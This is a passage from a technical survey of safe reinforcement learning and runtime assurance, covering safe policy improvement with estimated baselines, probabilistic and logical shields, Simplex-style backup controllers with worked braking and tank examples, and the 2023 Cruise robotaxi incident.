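SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities, so it requires them as input. A hospital may have records of what its doctors did but no rule that gives the probability of each treatment. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates the probabilities from the observed frequencies instead. If the log contains 40 visits to a state and an action was taken on 10 of them, the estimated baseline takes that action with probability 0.25. In a state that does not appear in the log, the estimated baseline chooses uniformly at random.

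The estimate weakens the guarantee in both of its parameters. If SPIBB with a known baseline has slack ζ and failure probability δ, the version with an estimated one has

ζ_new = ζ + (2R_max/(1 − γ)) × √((3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′))/(2n)),

δ_new = δ + 2δ′,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward, n is the number of runs in the log and δ′ is a number that the user chooses. The proof applies SPIBB's guarantee to the estimated baseline, on the grounds that this policy could have produced the log. It then bounds the difference in return between the estimated baseline and the true one.

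The extra slack does not depend on SPIBB's threshold, so the user can't reduce it by making the algorithm more cautious. Even returning the estimated baseline unchanged is no longer certain to be safe. With 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.025, the extra slack is about 5 for a log of 10,000 runs. Returns in the gridworld lie between 0 and 1, so a slack that large guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 25 million runs. Longer runs don't reduce it, because the states within a run depend on one another and the formula uses only the number of runs.

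In experiments, estimating the baseline reduced performance much less than the bound allows. On the random environments with η = 0.9, the estimated baseline was slightly worse than the true one on average when logs were small, and much worse in the bottom 1% of cases. SPIBB had the same weakness on the smallest logs, but with around 100 runs in the log, its bad cases were about as good as with the true baseline. On average, it did slightly better with the estimate. Simão and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimate can help. In some states the estimate happens to favour the best action, which improves the new policy. In others it favours a bad action, but the algorithm can often avoid those states.

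For the harder helicopter task, Simão and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the baseline's actions and repeated the experiment on 1,000 logs of each size. The true baseline's average return was 2.27.

| Method | Average return, 3,000 steps | Better than true baseline | Average return, 10,000 steps | Better than true baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated baseline alone | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3.2% |
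| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft version, true baseline | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft version, estimated baseline | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
| Reward penalty | 0.37 | 0.6% | 3.16 | 87.6% |

With 10,000 steps, SPIBB performs only slightly worse when the baseline is unknown. With 3,000, it returns a policy worse than the true baseline about 42% of the time if the baseline is unknown, compared with 7% if it is known. The average of 2.29 doesn't show how often this happens, because it is almost the same as the baseline's.

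Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, give a reason to distrust an estimated baseline where SPIBB relies on it. SPIBB falls back on the baseline in rarely observed situations, where the estimate rests on very few observations. If a state occurs once in the log, the estimated baseline always takes the action recorded there, even if the true baseline takes it one time in a hundred. In a small environment they designed to show the problem, SPIBB with an estimated baseline found the optimal policy less often as the log grew, because the log began to include misleading rare events. Its performance recovered only with very large logs. The result shows a weakness in the method but not how often the safety guarantee fails, because they didn't measure how often SPIBB did worse than the baseline.

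Their own algorithm assigns a value of zero, the lowest possible in their setting, to every state-action pair that appears too rarely in the log. It therefore avoids those pairs instead of copying what the baseline seems to do there. The theorem compares the resulting policy with the best policy that seldom leaves the well-covered part of the environment. That best policy can be better than the baseline, but the theorem implies improvement over the baseline only if the baseline also seldom leaves the well-covered part.

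### Baselines that already do harm

A guarantee on return doesn't protect against harms that the return leaves out. If the baseline takes a dangerous action in a state with little data, SPIBB copies it. In *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026), policies trained to imitate the whole log exceeded the limit on unsafe events in most of the 15 simulated robot tasks. On one walking task, the average was 175 against a limit of 20.

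Haroon and Fleming address this by filtering the log before training a policy to copy it. A learned score ranks whole runs by safety, and a statistical test on 200 yes-or-no labels certifies that at most 25% of the selected runs are unsafe, with a failure probability of 0.1. When the test can't establish this, the procedure issues no certificate and makes a cautious selection instead. It issued a certificate on four of the 15 tasks. The policies trained on the selections stayed within budget on 12, but the certificate covers only the training data, not the policy.

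Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, instead give every objective its own reward and its own guarantee:

Pr(for every objective k, ρ_k(π) − ρ_k(π_b) > −ζ) > 1 − δ.

The user still chooses weights, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum of the returns. Even if the user chooses the weights carelessly, the algorithm can no longer accept a loss on one objective in exchange for a gain on another. The separate condition on harm ruled out the candidate in the dosing example in the same way.

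The algorithm starts from the soft version of SPIBB, with its budget ε for uncertain changes, and adds a condition for each objective in each state:

Σ π(a|s) × Adv_k(s, a) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the actions. Adv_k(s, a) is the gain in objective k, according to the fitted model, from taking action a once and then following the baseline. This is stricter than the guarantee requires, because it rules out accepting slightly more harm in one state in return for much less in another. It also makes the problem easy to solve, as a small linear programme for each state.

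The proved slack is εv_max/(1 − γ), where v_max is the largest possible value. Satija and colleagues tried ε = 0.01, 0.1 and 1 with γ = 0.99, which gives slacks of 1, 10 and 100 times v_max. Two returns can differ by at most 2v_max, so the bound rules out some outcomes only when ε = 0.01. The proof also builds on the theory of the soft version, part of which Scholl and colleagues corrected a year later, and it probably needs the same correction.

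The experiments are more encouraging. In 100 random 10 × 10 grids, an agent had to reach a goal quickly while avoiding pits. A policy failed if it did worse than the baseline on either objective. Policies chosen only to maximise the weighted sum often failed, however large the log was. Policies that also met the per-state conditions, but had no limit on uncertain changes, still failed often on small logs. With both the conditions and the limit, the failure rate stayed below the permitted 10% at every log size. A multi-objective version of the 2015 algorithm, which tests each of d objectives at level δ/d, was also safe, but it improved less on the baseline than the SPIBB version did with a well-tuned ε.

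Satija and colleagues also used intensive-care records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first objective gave 100 points for survival and −100 for death. The second penalised any treatment that patients in a similar condition had received fewer than ten times in the training data. The table gives estimates computed from held-out records.

| Policy | Survival (higher is better) | Rare treatments (lower is better) |
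|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum, survival only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB, survival only | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB, equal weights | 86.8 | 2.5 |

A survival score of 97.7 would mean that about 99% of patients lived, compared with about 82% under the clinicians. That is hard to believe, and the policy behind it relies heavily on treatments with little evidence. In 722 of the model's 750 patient states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A policy trained only on survival recommended vasopressors in 562 of those states, while multi-objective SPIBB with equal weights recommended them in 93. But the unconstrained method also met both conditions with equal weights. Satija and colleagues call this a rare case and say such weights are generally hard to find.

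When all treatments with fewer than 100 uses in a given patient state were deleted from the data, the policy trained on the remaining records had an estimated survival score of 11.3, far below the clinicians'. Penalising those treatments instead gave a score of 86.8, so some uncommon treatments were apparently important.

All these conditions permit as much harm as the baseline causes, but the same theory can support an absolute limit. Suppose the agent in the grid may spend at most two steps in pits, and the baseline spends three. If the model predicts that a new policy saves two steps and the error bound is half a step, the new policy spends at most 1.5 steps in pits and passes. If the error bound is 1.5 steps, the new policy is only guaranteed to spend at most 2.5 steps in pits, which is over the limit, so the algorithm should return "No Solution Found". Returning the baseline is no longer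 safe, because it exceeds the limit too.

### Shielding the baseline

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* sets an absolute limit on the risk of each action. A shield removes actions that are too dangerous, first from the baseline and then from everything SPIBB may choose. The user must specify which states are unsafe, which target states the system should reach, and which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The method has four steps:

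1. Use the log to compute an interval for the probability of each possible transition, wide enough that all the intervals are correct together with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. For each action in each state, compute the worst-case risk, which is the highest probability within these intervals of failing to reach a target safely, assuming that the safest available actions follow.
3. Forbid every action whose worst-case risk is θ or more. In each state, divide the baseline's probability for the forbidden actions equally among the allowed ones. The result is the shielded baseline.
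4. Run SPIBB with the shielded baseline, and never let it choose a forbidden action.

The half-width of each interval is √(ln(2m/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of times the state-action pair was observed and m is the number of possible transitions. An 8 × 8 grid with four actions and three outcomes per action has 768 transitions. With δ = 0.1, the half-width is 0.22 after 100 observations and 0.07 after 1,000. Suppose an action led into a hole in 10% of its logged uses and is otherwise harmless. After 100 observations its worst-case risk is 32%, so a shield with θ = 0.2 forbids it. After 1,000 the risk is 17%, and the shield allows it.

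This reverses SPIBB's treatment of some rare actions. SPIBB keeps a rare action at its baseline probability because there is too little data to justify changing it, while the shield forbids the action if it might lead to danger. In the earlier four-action SPIBB example, the baseline probabilities were 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If the shield forbids action 4, the shielded baseline probabilities become 0.167, 0.467, 0.367 and 0. SPIBB then leaves the rare action 1 at 0.167 and gives the remaining 0.833 to action 3. With the same estimated action values, the new policy has a value of 2.67, compared with 3.0 without the shield.

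In the example, shielding also lowers the baseline's value from 2.6 to 2.2. SPIBB's guarantee now applies to the shielded baseline, so a policy worth 2.4 would count as an improvement even though it earns less than the policy already in use. That loss may be acceptable if it removes a danger, but a user who also wants a return no lower than before has to check the return separately.

The paper compares shielded and unshielded versions of SPIBB, and of a second method that penalises uncertain values, on four benchmarks with 1,000 runs for each log size. It estimates the baseline from the log throughout.

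| Benchmark | Danger | θ | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random environments, 50 states | Five trap states | 0.2 | Better, but average return slightly below zero on small logs |
| Wet Chicken, a boat on a river | Going over a waterfall | 0.2 | Better on small logs |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 grid | Falling through a hole | 0.2 | Almost never a negative return |
| Pacman, about 118,000 states | Two ghosts | 0.01 | Worst-1% average above the unshielded mean at every log size |

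In Pacman, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all the unshielded runs. The baseline followed a simple rule half the time and moved at random the other half, and because the environment is so large, SPIBB must copy the baseline in most states. Removing the dangerous moves from such a poor baseline probably explains much of the gain. The shield also uses information about which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, which the unshielded methods don't get. With large logs, the shielded and unshielded versions usually performed about equally well.

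On small Frozen Lake logs, the shielded policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. Unexpectedly, the shielded baseline got worse in some benchmarks as the log grew, because narrower intervals let more actions pass the fixed threshold θ. All four benchmarks give unsafe states a negative reward, so ordinary optimisation already favours avoiding them. The experiments don't test the harder case in which the reward does not penalise the danger.

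The guarantee also doesn't limit the total risk of a "safe policy". With probability at least 1 − δ, each allowed action has a true risk of at most θ if the safest actions follow it. But the policy need not choose the safest actions next, and the shield doesn't count risks already taken. Suppose a route has five steps, and each offers a safe action and a profitable one with a 19% chance of disaster. With θ = 0.2 and exact knowledge of the risks, the shield allows the profitable action every time. A policy that always takes it gets through safely with probability 0.81⁵, or about 35%.

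## Handing control to a backup controller or shield

Limiting the risk of each action, as the shielded version of SPIBB does, still lets risks add up over a run. If engineers know how the system responds to its controls, a backup controller can give a stronger guarantee by taking over while it can still prevent an accident.

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test and upgrade controllers on safety-critical equipment. It has a main controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a backup controller that is simple enough to verify, and a decision module that chooses at every step which controller acts.

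The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system's designers did not have to prove anything about the pilot. The same is true when the main controller is a neural network, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the safety verification.

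### The safety argument

The decision module has to check more than whether the next state is free of accidents. A car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that break no rule now from the smaller set in which the system can keep obeying the rules.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable states as the largest set R that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

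s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R,

where β(s) is the backup's action in state s and f gives the next state. Once the system is in R, the backup can keep it there indefinitely. The proof that the whole system is safe is an induction over time steps:

1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. At each step, the decision module predicts where the main controller's action would lead. If that state is recoverable, the action goes ahead.
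3. If it is not, the backup acts instead. The current state is recoverable, so the backup's action leads to another recoverable state.

The system therefore visits only recoverable states, all of which are safe. The argument works for any main controller, including a faulty or malicious one, but it requires an accurate model, a correct reading of the current state and a check that finishes in time. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is invalid if the real system deviates significantly from the model.

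The proof covers only safety, so the combined system can be worse at its task than the backup alone. The safety requirement may also leave out some harms. Phan and colleagues test an artificial pancreas whose backup turns off the insulin pump. A state counts as recoverable if blood glucose stays at or above 4 mmol/L with the pump off. A main controller that never delivered insulin would meet this requirement but leave a person with type 1 diabetes dangerously ill.

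### A braking example

Suppose a car's backup controller brakes in a straight line with deceleration a. From speed v, the car stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 20 m/s, this distance is 25 m if the backup brakes at 8 m/s² and 50 m if it brakes at 4 m/s².

The main controller is driving the car at a steady 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The decision module runs every 0.1 seconds, so the car covers 2 m between decisions. The strong backup therefore has to take over once the obstacle is less than 27 m away, and the weak one once it is less than 52 m away. At 40 m, the decision module accepts the main controller's action if the strong backup is installed and rejects it if the weak one is. With the same main controller, the weak backup takes over 1.25 seconds earlier than the strong one.

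The car's brakes may be capable of 8 m/s² in both cases. A main controller that planned to brake hard from 30 m would then stop in time, but the decision module has no guarantee that the main controller will carry out the plan, so its decision must be based only on what the backup would do.

A weak backup also lowers the car's maximum allowed speed when no obstacle is in sight. If the sensors detect obstacles up to 40 m away, the car must always be able to stop within 40 m. Ignoring the control period, the strong backup allows about 25 m/s and the weak one about 18 m/s, so with the weak backup the car may never drive at 20 m/s.

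### A delivery robot on a narrow path

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) measured this drawback on a simulated delivery robot. The robot had to stay within 1 m of a planned path, as it would on a pavement 2 m wide. The main controller, a neural network trained on logged data, had a top speed of 1 m/s. The backup steered towards a point 1 m ahead on the path and drove at no more than 0.5 m/s.

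To find the recoverable states, Jäger and colleagues simulated the backup from 11,907 starting positions on each of 100 random paths. Within the region they accepted, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path before the backup brought it under control. They subtracted the 0.05 m that the robot can travel in one control period and used the resulting 0.631 m to set the switching boundary. After a switch, the backup kept control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest time it had taken to settle.

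They then ran eight controllers 30 times on each of two tracks. They included a version of the network whose training they had cut short so that it would behave unsafely. The table gives the results for a square track with sharp corners.

| Controller | Average distance from path (m) | Largest distance (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, fully trained | 0.305 | 1.375 | 0.730 |
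| Network, training cut short | 1.092 | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Backup alone | 0.164 | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Simplex, fully trained network | 0.182 | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| Simplex, training cut short | 0.198 | 0.936 | 0.500 |

Both networks broke the 1 m limit when they drove alone but stayed within it under Simplex. On this track, though, the Simplex versions were hardly faster than the backup and followed the path less closely. The long wait before switching back probably explains much of this. At 0.5 m/s the robot covers about 6 m in 12.45 seconds, and the sides of the track are 7.5 to 10 m long, so a switch at one corner left the backup in control for most of the way to the next. On a gently curving track, where the fully trained network rarely if ever needed the backup, its Simplex version was about 9% faster than the backup and slightly more accurate.

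The region was only an estimate, and the largest distances under Simplex, 0.708 m and 0.936 m, both exceeded the predicted 0.681 m. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the sharp corners, which their random paths had not covered. The 1 m limit left enough room for the error in all 30 runs, but the true violation rate could still be as high as about 10% at the 95% confidence level.

They conclude that any performance gain is limited by the backup's ability to ensure safety, and suggest using several backups. A state is then recoverable if any of them can keep the system safe from there, so adding a backup never shrinks the recoverable region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) applies this approach to path tracking. Its method computes the safe region for the current context at run time and switches between backups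 to give the main controller more freedom. The system stayed safe under injected faults in tests that included simulation and a physical robot.

### Shields computed from a logical requirement

For a system with finitely many states, a computer can work out the recoverable region exactly, without a hand-built backup. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start from a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time. Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Each time the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open.

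The method treats control as a game. The agent chooses actions, and an imaginary opponent chooses the worst outcome that the model allows. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes how to solve this game. The algorithm marks all unsafe states as dangerous. It then adds every state from which the opponent can force the game into a dangerous state, and repeats this until there are none left to add. The remaining states are the winning region, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the game inside it.

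In the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, which would take a level of 94 to the limit of 100. The shield also stops an open valve from closing until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can drain before a closed valve may open again.

A recoverable state in Simplex is one that a particular backup can keep safe, whereas the winning region contains every state that some strategy could keep safe in the model. In the braking example, the winning region would contain every state from which the best braking and steering the car can manage would keep it safe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always enforces the requirement and never blocks an action unnecessarily, given what the model allows.

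Both results depend on a model that includes everything the real environment might do. The model needs no probabilities and can leave out whatever is irrelevant to safety, such as the energy used by the tank's heater. But a rough model can make the shield forbid safe actions. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, it would be safe to open the valve at 96 litres, but the shield would still forbid it.

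A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before the agent chooses, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe action afterward. Replacement works even on a finished policy that nobody can modify. During training, however, it can lead the agent to credit the reward to the wrong action, so Koenighofer and colleagues advise crediting it to the substituted action.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the water tank. No shielded agent broke its requirement, and all of them performed at least as well as the unshielded agents. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. The conditions were favourable, since the grid-world shields had an exact model of the environment. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained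 with a shield outperformed agents that received one only after training. This makes sense because an agent that trains with the shield can plan around its interventions.

### When no action is certainly safe

The game treats unlikely events the same as likely ones. A delivery drone can't rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically enough, so an absolute shield might not let it take off. Probabilistic shields, like the one added to SPIBB, accept an action if the chance of an accident within a fixed number of steps is at most ε, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. A shield could also track the risks already taken, but Koenighofer and colleagues note that such methods tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

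Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for the whole policy. Their shield admits exactly the policies that meet the required probability of safety in the worst case over a set of possible transition probabilities. The user needs to know only this set. They also combine the shield with existing methods for estimating the set from samples, in which case the guarantee holds with high probability.

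A system with even a small chance of failure at every step will almost certainly fail if it runs long enough. Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2019), in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, reject a main controller's input when the estimated probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. Their guarantee covers a limited period, which must be short enough for the safest available controller to meet the threshold.

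### Simulating the backup from the current state

Computing a safe region in advance becomes impractical when the state has many variables. Shields can now handle models with billions of states, according to Koenighofer and colleagues, but real applications may need far more. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids the problem by checking only the state the system is about to enter. At each step, the algorithm predicts the next state under the learned policy and simulates the backup controller from there for up to N steps. If the simulation avoids unsafe states and reaches a state where the backup can provably keep the system safe forever, the system takes the learned action. Otherwise, it takes the backup's action.

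The backup consists of a recovery policy and an equilibrium policy. In a running robot, for example, the recovery policy brings the robot to a standstill and the equilibrium policy keeps it upright. Only the equilibrium policy needs a proof in advance. The recovery policy can be another neural network, because the simulation shows each time whether it will work. If the recovery policy is poor, more simulations fail and the shield intervenes more often, but the system remains safe.

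Bastani proves safety by the induction given earlier, assuming known deterministic dynamics and a start in a state that the equilibrium policy can hold. His test task is to move a cart slowly to the right while keeping its pole nearly upright. In 100 random runs of the length used in training, the learned policy was always safe with or without the shield, and it travelled further without it. In runs five times as long, the unshielded policy spent almost no time in safe states, while the shielded one was always safe. When Bastani removed the recovery policy, the system stayed safe but the cart hardly moved, because it could never leave the small region where the equilibrium policy works.

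Bastani notes that the theoretical guarantee doesn't strictly hold even here, because he calculated that small region from a polynomial approximation of the cart's motion. He adds that such approximations are very accurate.

Later versions need less exact knowledge of the dynamics. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) replaces the single simulated path with sets of states that the system might reach. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics from data and accounts for the uncertainty of its predictions. It still assumes the user can supply a backup and a region where that backup is safe.

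### Checking the backup's plan instead of the backup

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the requirement to verify any part of the backup in advance. Their backup proposes plans, and the decision module always keeps one plan that has passed its check. Each step works as follows:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
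2. The backup proposes a sequence of commands that begins with it.
3. The decision module checks that the whole sequence is safe, and that the system stays safe if the last command then repeats forever.
4. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan.

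In the braking example, the stored plan might be "continue for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop". If the backup next outputs an absurd plan, the car brakes.

The proof assumes a safe plan at the start, an accurate model and a decision module that never accepts an unsafe plan, but nothing about the quality of either controller. A decision module that rejected every new plan would meet these conditions too, just as an unchanged baseline always passes a test of improvement. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the main controller keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. Users can rarely establish all three conditions for a complex system, so in practice they can only learn how often the main controller will lose control from simulation or use.

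In their largest test, simulated F-16s started evenly spaced around a circle, and the main controller sent each one straight across through the centre, which would have caused a collision. The backup consisted of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft, which Mehmood and colleagues adapted to larger groups without verifying the result. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The table compares the networks alone with the same networks under Black-Box Simplex.

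| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three and fifteen aircraft, the backup was unsafe on its own, but the system with the check was safe. With four, both versions were safe, and Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer together because it changed their intended routes less.

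Each row describes one scenario, and the decision module appears to have predicted the flights with the same model that generated them. A margin of half a foot among 15 aircraft would be unreliable if the model were even slightly wrong. The method can allow for such errors by checking every position an aircraft might reach. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simple robots, and each check took about two milliseconds.

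Computing time could be a problem for the aircraft. The simulation ran on a laptop at about 55 times real time per aircraft, and the system made a decision every two seconds. A single processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn could therefore look only about seven seconds ahead before each decision, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. If the check ran out of time, the aircraft would remain safe but would follow the stored plan instead of the main controller.

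### Retraining the main controller

In the original Simplex design, the backup stays in control until someone re-enables the main controller. Neural Simplex switches back automatically, and it retrains the main controller, a neural network, while the backup is in control. During this time, the network continues to propose actions. A simulator computes where each action would have led, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region.

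Phan and colleagues tried this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.2 m to stop. At that speed, the backup takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. It returns control once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The gap between the two distances prevents rapid switching between controllers.

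The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points, ending a run as soon as the network proposed an unrecoverable action.

| Outcome of run | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
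| Out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Another three million steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates came from situations where the network was making mistakes. However, the obstacles were the same in training and testing. The safety proof covers the rover only while the decision module supervises it, and Phan and colleagues leave bounding the benefit of retraining to future work. The retrained network still fails in eight of every 1,000 runs, so it still needs the backup.

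How the network learns from its rejected actions strongly affects whether it is safe without the backup. In a separate experiment with an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some controllers as a simple shield would, replacing each unrecoverable action with a safe one and letting the controller learn only from the replacement. When these controllers ran without the backup, they proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Controllers penalized for each rejected action completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. An accident-free record behind a shield is therefore no evidence that a controller would be safe without one.

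## When the backup action is weak or unsafe

A controller that relies on a backup is only as safe as the backup in the situations where the backup takes over. The safety argument for Simplex and shields holds only while its assumptions about the backup, sensors and timing are true. Engineers can protect these assumptions by making the backup very cautious, but this reduces the whole system's performance.

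### States the backup cannot save

A common switching rule lets the main controller continue as long as a simulation of it avoids unsafe states. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a three-state example in which this rule fails. The main controller's first move leads to a state that breaks no requirement, but from there both controllers lead to an accident. The rule permits the move, so it switches to the backup too late to prevent the accident. Simulating further ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because a longer chain of such states can put the accident beyond any fixed horizon.

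The remedy is to switch at the edge of the recoverable region, but engineers have to know where that edge is. In simulated cruise control, Miller and colleagues calculated this region by hand. The following vehicle still broke the distance limit in two of three starting conditions when the switch relied on simulations, and in one of three when it relied on reachability analysis, which computes every state the system might enter. If the region is correct and the lookahead is accurate, no start inside the region should lead to a violation, so the altered starting positions may have been outside it.

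Jäger and colleagues also found starting positions from which the delivery robot, under its backup, never settled on the path. In one seemingly harmless case, the robot started half a metre from the path and pointed almost along it. The backup always steered towards a point 1 m ahead, which made the robot swing from side to side on a winding path. To exclude such cases, Jäger and colleagues had to accept a smaller region than the 1 m limit alone would have allowed.

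### Faults that reach both controllers

A backup adds less protection when it relies on the same sensors or model as the main controller. Suppose the main controller needs the backup on one trip in 1,000, and the backup fails one time in 100 when it takes over. If the failures are independent, an accident happens on one trip in 100,000. But if a camera fault makes both controllers fail on one trip in 10,000, accidents are at least ten times as frequent, however good the backup is otherwise.

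*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of systems that plan with learned predictions, warns that components can fail together when they share data and internal representations. In its hypothetical example, a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and discovers the error too late to stop. A decision module that used the same prediction would approve the path too.

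### What a timid backup costs

Miller and colleagues change their three-state example so that the main controller can return safely from the second state, but the backup still causes an accident there. The recoverable region then contains only the starting state. Because of the backup's weakness alone, a switch based on that region never lets the main controller act, even though the main controller could safely run all the time.

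Their alternative is to learn when to switch. The training algorithm earns a reward of 1 for each step on which the main controller acts, and entering an unsafe state costs

1/(γⁿ(1 − γ)),

where n is the number of states. In the experiments, they replaced n with the length of a run. With γ = 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,485, while the rewards of a whole run can't exceed 200. Even on the last step, the discounted penalty cancels everything the run could have earned. Always choosing a safe backup earns zero, so the best switching rule must be safe if any safe rule exists.

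The proof applies to the best rule, which training a neural network may not find. In one task, the network needed twice as many units per layer as in the others before it produced a safe rule. The table shows how much of the time the main controller was in charge, averaged over 100 randomised runs.

| Task | Reachability analysis | Learned switching |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 19.5% | 65.3% |
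| Steering behind a leader | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| Steering with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four followers | 53.8% | 46.8% |

Neither method broke a safety limit in these runs, though 100 runs without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Only the cruise-control comparison tests the drawbacks of using a recoverable region. In the other tasks, the region was too hard to compute, so the reachability method switched at the unsafe states themselves and had no proof of safety either.

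More time under the main controller doesn't always mean better performance. In the steering task without an obstacle, the follower's average distance from the leader was 177 with learned switching and 99 with reachability analysis. When Miller and colleagues rewarded the follower for holding its position instead, the learned rule for cruise control used the main controller only 5.6% of the time.

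Jäger and colleagues' results include a more direct measure of lost performance. Regulated Pure Pursuit, a standard path-following program, averaged 0.95 m/s on the square track and never strayed more than 0.734 m from the path. The Simplex system with the fully trained network strayed almost as far at about half the speed. The standard program had no safety analysis, but its results suggest that the backup's speed limit of 0.5 m/s was stricter than the task required. A faster backup with a verified region would probably have recovered more speed than further training of the network.

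### Cruise: pulling over after a collision

Two incidents in San Francisco show the effects a default manoeuvre can have on public roads. Neither company described its default as formally proved when it explained the incident.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the company designed its robotaxis to respond to a collision in a way that minimised "safety risks and other disruption". In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over makes sense for safety, since a car stopped in a traffic lane obstructs other vehicles and may be hit by one. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, adds that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged the design. He also notes that the industry's term for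 the goal, a "minimal risk condition", means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least risky option.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The car braked but hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped, then about a twentieth of a second later began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

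The software had classified the collision as a side impact. The car had tracked the pedestrian only intermittently in the last two seconds, and its own body blocked the laser sensors' view of the area where it hit her. The car therefore chose its default based on perception that had already failed. Cruise also reported a contributing map error. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to change lanes. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

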